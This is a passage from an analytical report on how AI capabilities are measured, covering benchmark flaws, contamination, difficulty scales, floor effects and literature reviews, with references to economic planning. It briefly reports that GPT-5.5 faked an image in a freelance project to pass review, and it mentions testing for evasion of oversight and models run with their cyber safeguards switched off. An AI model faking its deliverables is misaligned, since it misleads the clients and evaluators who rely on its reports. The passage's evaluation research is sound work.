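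The review ends by recommending that benchmark designers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Some of these recommendations are easy to follow. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, designers can test separately whether the model can produce that format, or let it try again after a formatting mistake. They can keep some items secret to check later models for contamination. They can also read the wrong answers to find out what caused them. If most errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, the test partly measures reading comprehension.

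Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K and found the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics problems. They were less satisfied with the inference from solving maths problems to logical reasoning. A benchmark that is valid for a modest claim can therefore be invalid for the more interesting claim people want to make with it.

### SWE-bench Verified

The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release themselves. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, was for a time a standard measure of how well AI can program. Its tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before programmers fixed the problem, and has to write a fix. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything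 else still works.

SWE-bench Verified looks better than most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, because its tasks are real and its scoring is automatic. To clean up the original SWE-bench, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems, then kept the best 500 for the Verified version, which it released in August 2024.

By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

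In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the problem report never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. For example, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the report described only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

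The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500. If no system could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be around 84%, and a model with 81% would be close to it. The benchmark could then hardly show whether the next model was slightly better or far better. This loss of information near the highest achievable score is called saturation, and here it began well below 100%.

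The benchmark was also contaminated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, but the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the entire six-month rise, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to find out what they had memorised. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the correct fix. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

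Faulty tests lower the score and memorised answers raise it, so we can't correct it by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks in which a review assisted by AI agents flagged 200 as broken and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because otherwise the highest possible score would be about 70%. Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem that the engineers named most often. Models may have passed other broken tasks by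 guessing or remembering requirements that weren't stated.

### Rating each item by the abilities it demands

Even a benchmark without such faults produces a percentage that depends on how hard its items are, just as a high jumper's success rate depends on the height of the bar. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose measuring the difficulty of each item. Nature published the work in 2026, but the figures here are from the preprint.

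They wrote 18 scales of demand. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure what makes an item harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, which helps to account for contamination. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need. For example, an item with ten simple sums is harder to get right than an item with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

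Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a description and three example items for every level. Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to the Nature version that the levels are logarithmic. At level l, a group of 10ˡ people (10 at level 1, 10,000 at level 4) should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who gets the item right. A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the levels by reading the descriptions, and nobody tested the items on such groups. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample, its ratings correlated well (0.86 on average) with levels that five people had agreed on by the Delphi method.

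The next step is to run a model on all the items and plot its success against demand, one scale at a time. Most items require several abilities, so a model might fail a science question because of the logic in it. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues use an item at level l of a scale only if its demands on the other scales are no higher than l. A question with level 4 for science and level 2 for logic counts towards the science curve but not the logic curve. They then fit a logistic curve:

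P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the ability in natural science was 4.3, and the average success rate on the items used to fit this curve was 62%. Repeating the level-5 items 500 times would make the test harder and bring the average below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

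An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can be relied on at level 4. Solving the formula for a 90% chance of success gives

d = a − 2.2/k

so if k were 2, for example, the model would reach 90% only at level 3.2. The OECD's levels are supposed to mean robust and reliable performance, and anyone who wants to convert these abilities into such levels has to choose a stricter threshold than 50%.

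The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. A civil service exam that its designers presented as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Most benchmarks in the collection did not require modelling other minds at all, and only about 300 items were usable for that scale, so a rating of social ability based on this collection would be poorly supported.

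If the scales describe something real, they should predict whether a model will solve an item it has not yet tried. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models. For each model, they trained a statistical program to predict success from the 19 numbers alone. They compared it with a language model trained on the full text of the questions and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The table shows the AUROC of each method. If we randomly pick one item that the model solved and one that it failed, AUROC is the probability that the method gave the solved item the better chance of success. Random guessing scores 0.5.

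| Items to predict | The 19 ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the ratings grows as the items become less familiar, as expected if they capture something general. But the average of 0.75 is still far from certainty, and the figure varies between models. On new benchmarks, it was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. The scales have no upper limit, but o1 solved 84% of the whole collection, which left few items hard enough to test it. Microsoft's summary reports "approximately 88% accuracy" on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. This may be a loose restatement of GPT-4o's AUROC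 of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a share of correct predictions.

The method appeals to planners mainly because it rates each ability separately and because a model's rating does not change when other models are added to the comparison. But so far the scales cover only text tasks, and they depend on a language model's estimate of what an item requires.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

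Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, deals with saturation in another way. When a benchmark becomes too easy, testers move on to a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, on one scale. This is the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

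score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best fit these scores. Models that were tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The equation contains only differences, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

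On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a difference of 10 points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%. The same difference in capability produces a much smaller difference in scores on WinoGrande, the easier test.

The index is quite good for comparing general progress. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Another index, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), compares 118 model versions and has a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch's. A high correlation is expected, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and any two indices that rise over time will correlate.

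The index is much less useful for rating a particular capability, since it combines all capabilities into one number. Ho and colleagues know this is unrealistic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Any faults in the benchmarks, including contamination, also affect the index, and mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented. The index uses each benchmark's average score rather than results for individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. For the hardest benchmarks, on which almost every model scores near zero, the estimated difficulty is probably too high.

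The numbers are hard to interpret. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published version. A model at 160 is evidently better than both, but a teacher can't tell from its score what it could do in a classroom. Ho and colleagues tried to translate capability into the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. They found that the two were closely related, but call this interpretation fairly speculative.

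### Describing and choosing benchmarks by facets

AIFS had the more practical problem of deciding which of thousands of benchmarks and competitions deserved attention. It commissioned Cohn and Hernández-Orallo to work on this, and they proposed describing each test by 18 facets. They sorted the facets into three groups adapted from professional standards for psychological tests: validity (what a test measures), consistency (how it measures it) and fairness (which systems it measures).

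| Group | Facet | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Capability | Does it measure a capability or only performance on a task? |
| | Coverage | Are the items representative or biased? |
| | Purpose | Is it for research, certification or something else? |
| | Realism | Is it a toy problem, a game, a realistic setting or real life? |
| | Reference | Is the score absolute or relative, for example to people? |
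| | Specificity | Do other skills affect the result? |
| Consistency | Adjustability | Can testers analyse or select items by features such as difficulty? |
| | Containedness | Can outside events interfere? |
| | Judgeability | Is the scoring automatic, manual or mixed? |
| | Reliability | Are there enough items or repetitions for a stable result? |
| | Reproducibility | Can others repeat exactly the same test? |
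| | Variation | Are the items fixed, altered or newly generated? |
| Fairness | Ambition | Is the goal short-term or long-term? |
| | Antecedents | Did designers create it for AI or adapt a human test? |
| | Autonomy | Does the system work alone, as a component or with others? |
| | Objectivity | Is there one independent specification for everyone? |
| | Partiality | Does it favour certain technologies or cultures? |
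| | Progression | Does it measure ability at one moment or its development? |

Some facets of a test have a preferred value. For example, a reliable test is better than an unreliable one, other things being equal. For other facets, the best value depends on what the user needs. A ministry that wants to know whether AI can help nurses might look for a realistic test in which the system works with people, even if its scoring is less automatic.

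Cohn and Hernández-Orallo tried the facets on 36 tests. They looked for popular tests from a variety of fields that were still in use and on which progress would indicate a notable change in what AI can do. Four students of AI-related subjects all rated the first 13 tests, and two of them rated each of the others. Most tests were rated reliable, with automatic scoring and little outside interference. About a third also measured skills they were not supposed to, which was especially common in language tests. Nearly all used fixed items, which makes contamination easier. Only one test measured how well AI works with people, and only one covered social and emotional abilities.

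The raters agreed easily on questions such as whether scoring was automatic. For a third to a half of the tests, they disagreed about whether the test measured a capability or just a task, whether its items were representative and whether other skills affected the result. *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial with 23 of the tests, in which raters often disagreed on the same three facets. These facets matter most for turning a score into a capability rating. Deciding them takes expert judgement, and experts disagree about them in much the same way as when they rate AI directly.

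## Why do benchmarks say so little about what AI cannot yet do?

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether AI can notice that a pupil has stopped listening, and finds no benchmark on which any system does this. If nobody has built such a test, AI may already have the capability. If a test exists and every system has failed it, we know that AI falls short, but usually not by how much.

### Capabilities that nobody tests

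A benchmark is most useful to AI researchers when the best systems solve some of its tasks but not most. If no system solves any, the benchmark can't show which of two new ideas works better, so researchers have little reason to build it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that designers often calibrate benchmarks against what earlier systems could do rather than against people, and often keep to tasks that are easy to grade. Checking whether a program runs is much easier than checking whether a teacher handled a bored pupil well.

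Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, looked for this pattern in 37 benchmarks from the release documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used an existing classification that groups mental functions into three tiers. AI has largely mastered the first tier, which includes understanding language. It has made partial progress on the second, which includes planning and logical reasoning. Researchers have rarely explored the third, which includes empathy, self-reflection, touch and lifelong learning. Mineault and colleagues had GPT-5.2 list the functions that each benchmark tests, and assigned the benchmark to the highest tier among those functions. They ran this step 50 times to see whether the classification was stable.

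Almost all the benchmarks were in the second tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, in which a system has to work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which it helps customers with their problems. In 2023, GPT-4's release documents still included several first-tier benchmarks. The companies' tests have therefore become harder as the models have improved, but few of them test abilities that the models still lack.

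Mineault and colleagues use "cognitive dark matter" to mean functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. For example, a report shows what its author concluded, but rarely how she noticed that her first approach was failing. They think models are weak at these functions because training data contain so little about them, and that the weakness often goes unnoticed because benchmarks neglect them too.

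The audit's method partly determines its result. If the third tier consists of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, few benchmarks would be expected to test them. Release documents also serve as advertising, so a company may leave out tests on which its model did badly. The finding still matters because developers work to improve the scores they publish.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the circularity by starting from a list that regulators use, the 13 capabilities that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names as relevant to large-scale risks. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, drawn from the 194,955 in six well-known benchmarks, by the capabilities and behavioural tendencies each question tests. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities,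 labelled the whole collection.

| Capability in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning and forecasting | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Control of physical systems | 277 |
| Use of tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
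| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues point out that even the largest number is misleading. About 6,600 of the 9,502 questions come from MMLU, a collection of plain-text exam questions. These questions may describe a diagram in words, but they don't include any diagrams.

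The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests, which would have added some coverage of tool use. They also left out SecureBio, although their survey had found it in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, and they acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests, often confidentially. But adding more exam questions would not fill some of these gaps. To find out whether a model evades oversight, a tester has to give it a task and an overseer from whom it could hide its actions.

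A third audit began with what people use AI for. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) took the 100 most common work tasks in a dataset of over four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude and assigned each to one or more of six capabilities. Reviewing work, such as correcting homework or commenting on an email's tone, was relevant to 58.9% of these tasks, weighted by how often people used Claude for them. Only technical assistance was relevant to more, at 65.1%. Miller and Tang then examined about 20 benchmarks that AI companies reported and searched the literature for others, but found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work.

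The gap in benchmark coverage is probably smaller than it looks. Miller and Tang let a task count towards several capabilities, but assigned each benchmark only to the one it tests most directly. They counted correcting software errors as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but counted SWE-bench Verified, which consists of such corrections, only as technical assistance. If they had treated tasks and benchmarks alike, they would have found some coverage for reviewing code, though still none for reviewing an essay or a budget.

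The three audits looked at benchmarks from 2025 or earlier, so designers may have closed some of the gaps since. But the audits started from quite different lists and still found some of the same gaps. Both Mineault's and Prandi's teams found little testing of learning from experience or of a model's knowledge of its own limits. These are hard to test with separate questions that each have one correct answer.

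### What a score of zero can hide

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that systems of different ability all score near zero. The effect is especially strong in long tasks, where errors add up. If a task has ten independent steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
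|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task requires ten steps to all succeed, a system whose success rate per step rises from 30% to 50% has improved a lot but will probably still fail the whole task in each of a hundred attempts. A rise from 90% to 95% per step is much smaller, yet it adds 25 percentage points to the final score. Anyone who tracks only the final score will therefore see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

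The number of attempts also limits what a zero can tell us. If the true success rate is q, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a task with ten steps, a 3% success rate corresponds to getting each step right 70% of the time. Zero out of 100 therefore doesn't distinguish a system that gets nothing right from one that gets most of the steps right.

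Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, since a system can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Mineault and colleagues checked this with data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time would be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Since GPT-4, it has been about 0.2, which means the risk declines as a task goes on.

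If a system completes a task half the time and its risk of failure stays constant throughout, it has a 0.1% chance of completing a task ten times as long. The curve that Mineault and colleagues fitted to recent models gives about 4%, and their curve for people gives about 20%. Recent models would therefore succeed more often than a constant risk implies, but a tester who made only a dozen attempts would still most likely record no successes.

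In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models in the title solved the network in every completed run. There were 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected it to last a lot longer. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the scores don't show what the public versions would do.

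The true rise in the success rate may have been smaller than the measured rise from 0% to 100%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its rate could have been as high as 22%. A rise from 22% to 78% is still large, since in a ten-step task it would require the error rate per step to fall from 14% to about 2.5%. The floor effect made the rise look more abrupt, but it can't explain all of it.

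A test with easier and harder parts gives a different picture of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a set of cyber challenges in four tiers. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top tier. On AISI's network, GPT-6 Astra seems to have gone from incapable to fully capable. On Irregular's challenges, it seems to have become two to four and a half times as successful, with a further floor still above it. (Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the tiers are not a reliable guide to what is hard for a model.)

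Testers can also give credit for unfinished work. An earlier AISI network had 32 steps. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16. If AISI had counted only complete successes, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that completed no steps. The average shows that it completed about half the steps, although they may not be equally hard and the last few may be the hardest.

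Some leaps, though, may not conceal steady progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), based on the company's own index of robot benchmarks, shows no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds rose 21-fold. Robots may have been improving all year at a level too low for the benchmarks to measure. But the kind of system at the top also changed, with general language models now in first and second place, ahead of systems designed for robots. These new systems may have been much better from the start. Either way, a planner who took a year of flat scores as a sign that manual work was safe for now would have been wrong within months.

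### Tests built ahead of AI

Designers can build a test before AI can do any part of the task. They can start from something people do, or from the hardest questions they can think of, and accept that every system will fail at first. If such tests worked as intended, planners would see a capability coming, which would answer much of the complaint about benchmarks. ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index are well-known attempts, and they gave very different amounts of warning.

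ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that ordinary people can solve, but only by working out the rules themselves. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% in September. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. As late as August, Mineault and colleagues had cited the ARC series as evidence that models struggle in unfamiliar situations.

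The first scores accurately measured the models available in March. They showed that people could do something the models could not, which most benchmarks do not show. But a score below 1% gave planners no reason to expect human-level results by the autumn. Although the test covered the right capability, it gave only about six months' notice of those results, and scores stayed near zero for most of that time.

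Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many subjects. It includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were low partly by design. The best models answered fewer than 10% correctly in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.5% correctly without tools in November 2025. These scores gave more useful warning than those of ARC-AGI-3 because there were intermediate results to follow, but the warning was about expert knowledge and reasoning. The exam gives little information about whether a model can run a laboratory, even if the model can answer difficult questions in organic chemistry.

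Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closest to what a labour ministry needs. It contains 240 projects collected from freelancers, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

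The best system initially scored 2.5%, or six projects, a result Import AI (2026) dates to October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, and Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. By July 2026, the record was 15.8%, set by Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI gives a provisional figure of 16.1% for July. The judges had then seen only 218 of Fable 5's projects because the US government had restricted access to the model, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains.

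At the start, the index also had a floor problem. The best system completed six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two, a difference that could easily be luck. Scale Labs therefore also had judges choose the better of two AI systems' work. These comparisons showed steady improvement even while nearly all the work was still unacceptable to a client.

Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%. At launch, each system could spend at most $30 on a project. By July 2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the money ran out. These changes improve elicitation, but they also mean that the growth rate combines the effects of better models, better tools and larger budgets.

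The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI, which gave some evidence of how well AI can review work, the capability for which Miller and Tang had found no benchmark. The AI judge agreed with people on the overall success rate of older models, which the Center had used to tune it. It was far too generous with newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which the judge could have noticed only by opening the underlying 3D model. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI was already better at comparing work than at deciding whether it was good enough.

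The index gave a fairly good warning about digital freelance work. Scores rose in visible steps, and Scale Labs recorded why projects failed, most often because of poor quality or missing parts. But the index doesn't support forecasts based on the length of a job. The formula p¹⁰ implies that longer tasks are harder, yet the Center found that models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

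Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index and two similar tests consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. In an actual job, somebody first has to find out what the client wants. Epoch AI tried to get closer to this by giving models 11 of its own staff's tasks, for which they had to gather the context themselves. Hong and colleagues report that in October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. A planner needs both results to see that AI can do much of the job but still can't do it unsupervised.

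For the capabilities that the audits found neglected, there are still few tests built before AI can pass them. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Robot benchmarks cover some physical work, and Playground's can still measure progress because many of their tasks remain unsolved. τ²-bench covers customer service, but a short conversation about a refund is very different from looking after a patient or earning a pupil's trust. Capabilities that take months to demonstrate are the hardest to test in advance. Testing whether an AI system can teach a class for a whole school year would take a year, and its developer would have replaced it several times by then.

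## How can research papers be turned into a capability rating?

Researchers often show that a machine can do something years before anyone builds a standard test for it or sells it as a product. Their papers usually describe the system, the task and the conditions under which the system worked, and often the cases in which it failed, so they can record partial success. For example, a robot that can carry a cup but not a full tray would score zero on an all-or-nothing test of waiting at tables, but a paper can report both what it can carry and what it can't.

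Stuart Elliott, who later wrote the OECD's account of its 2016 pilot, made the case for using such papers in "Anticipating a Luddite Revival", a 2014 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argued that several decades can pass between the first demonstration of a technology and its wide use. Even a simple application such as electronic invoicing can take decades to spread, because firms have to pay for the new system and train their staff. Engineers may also have to make a research system cheaper or faster before anyone wants to buy it. Planners can therefore use papers to learn early what machines will be able to do at work, but not to predict when machines will start doing it.

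### From papers to a level

A literature synthesis that ends in a rating has five steps.

1. **Define the body of papers.** The reviewer chooses the journals or databases and the years before she starts reading. If she picked papers one by one, she could easily favour those that confirm what she already believes.
2. **Record what each system did and where it failed.** "A robot fetched drinks" is not enough. She also needs to know which drinks, in whose flat, how often it succeeded and what confused it.
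3. **Sort the results by capability.** A robot that fetches drinks when someone asks for them provides evidence about language, vision and movement.
4. **Compare the results with described human tasks.** O\*NET's scale for written comprehension, for example, puts understanding road signs at level 2, an apartment lease at level 4 and a manual for repairing missile guidance systems at level 6.
5. **Assign a level.** The reviewer decides which of the described tasks the systems could match, allowing for the failures she recorded.

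Another reviewer could repeat the first three steps and would probably get similar results. The last two require judgement, because no paper tests a system on the missile manual itself. The reviewer has to decide whether, say, answering school chemistry questions is harder than understanding a lease.

### Elliott's review of two magazines

Elliott took his articles from *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, from 2003 to 2012. They were technical enough to describe what the systems did, but a non-specialist could follow them. He assumed that these magazines publish work that has only just become feasible, since it has to produce promising results but be new enough to interest readers. To avoid being too optimistic, he looked for the systems' limits, which often concerned the range of topics a system could handle or the complexity of its surroundings.

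| Area | Articles | Examples from 2003–2007 | Examples from 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 15 | Translating car assembly instructions; giving a conference talk and taking questions | Answering *Jeopardy* quiz questions; following spoken orders to fetch laundry |
| Reasoning | 21 | Deciding on insurance applications; explaining answers to chemistry questions | Solving crosswords; processing immigration forms |
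| Vision | 22 | Finding a ping-pong ball; identifying cars at a junction | Identifying types of fish; finding drinks in an apartment |
| Movement | 17 | Moving pallets in a factory; grasping lettuces | Driving in traffic; making pancakes from a packet mix |

The numbers add up to 75, but there were fewer systems than that because many of them combined several capabilities.

The language systems could typically handle a few pages of text. Those from the first five years each kept to a single topic, but some later ones used the Web to deal with any topic. The reasoning systems were often very good within their specialism. Some solved crosswords or played *Jeopardy* at expert level, and one did about as well as the average advanced high-school student on a chemistry exam. The early articles contained no evidence of broad common sense, although some later systems used the Web to reason about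 many subjects.

Elliott then used O\*NET, which rates the abilities each occupation requires on a scale from 1 to 7 and describes example tasks for levels 2, 4 and 6. He divided the abilities into one group for language and reasoning and another for vision and movement. For each occupation, he took the highest level required in each group. About 81% of American jobs needed no more than level 4 in either group.

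He judged that the research systems were also at roughly level 4 in all four areas. This implied that technology could in principle replace workers in about 80% of jobs over the next few decades. The remaining jobs were mostly in fields that require more language and reasoning, such as health care, education, science, engineering and law.

Elliott called these results only suggestive and pointed out two problems with matching machines to jobs. A list of abilities can leave out something important, such as the common sense a receptionist needs when a customer makes an unexpected request. This would make the job look easier to automate than it is. A machine may also do the job differently from people, as the cotton gin did when it replaced the finger movements of workers who picked seeds out of cotton. The job would then look harder to automate than it is.

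### From one success to a general level

A successful demonstration proves that AI can do one task at a level. A rating implies that it can do most of them. To see how far apart these are, suppose that researchers try to build systems for 300 different language tasks at level 4 and succeed with 15. Now suppose instead that they try 20 such tasks and succeed with 15. If they publish only their successes, a reviewer will find 15 articles in both cases, although AI managed 5% of the tasks in one case and 75% in the other. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 15.)

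The limits that researchers report help to some extent in judging how broad a system's ability is. A system that can translate only car assembly instructions is evidence of a much narrower ability than one that can translate anything, even if both did equally well in their demonstrations. But researchers may not know all of their system's limits, particularly if they tried it only in their own laboratory.

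Another difficulty is that the articles describe many different systems. If a robot has level 4 in movement and level 1 in language, and a chatbot has the reverse, the best results are level 4 in both, but neither machine could do a job that requires both. Experts in the AIFS numeracy study disagreed on a similar point, with some imagining one general system and others a collection of narrow ones. This is less of a problem for Elliott's review because many of the systems it covers combined capabilities, though they did so for particular tasks.

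The rating also depends heavily on the reviewer's final judgement. Playing *Jeopardy* at expert level is beyond most people, so a reviewer might have put reasoning well above level 4. Elliott kept it in the middle of the scale, which seems sensible given how narrow most of the systems were. But someone stricter about narrowness could have chosen level 3, and he reports no second reader's ratings to compare with his. Many occupations were in the middle of the scale, so a rating of 3 would probably have reduced the 81% considerably.

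More than a decade later, the ratings for language and reasoning look far too low for today's AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Elliott imagined that displaced workers might move into these fields, among others. He warned that the example tasks at level 6 might come within reach after several more decades of research, but for much written work it took little more than one decade.

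Movement has advanced much more slowly than language. Elliott's articles included a robot that fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed household work among the things most experts agreed AI could not usefully do. Some of the other demonstrations did lead to products, such as the driverless taxis that now operate in several cities, and robots have recently improved quickly on Playground's benchmarks. Elliott was writing about the next few decades, which are not over, so he may still be right about manual work. But he rated language and movement at about the same level, so his ratings did not indicate that language would advance so much faster.

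He recommended repeating such reviews once or twice a decade. That would now be far too infrequent for language, where the whole period from the first version of ChatGPT to systems that pass medical exams could fall between two reviews.

### Reviews by large groups

Elliott could read his articles himself. The literature on AI is now so large that governments ask big groups of specialists to synthesise it.

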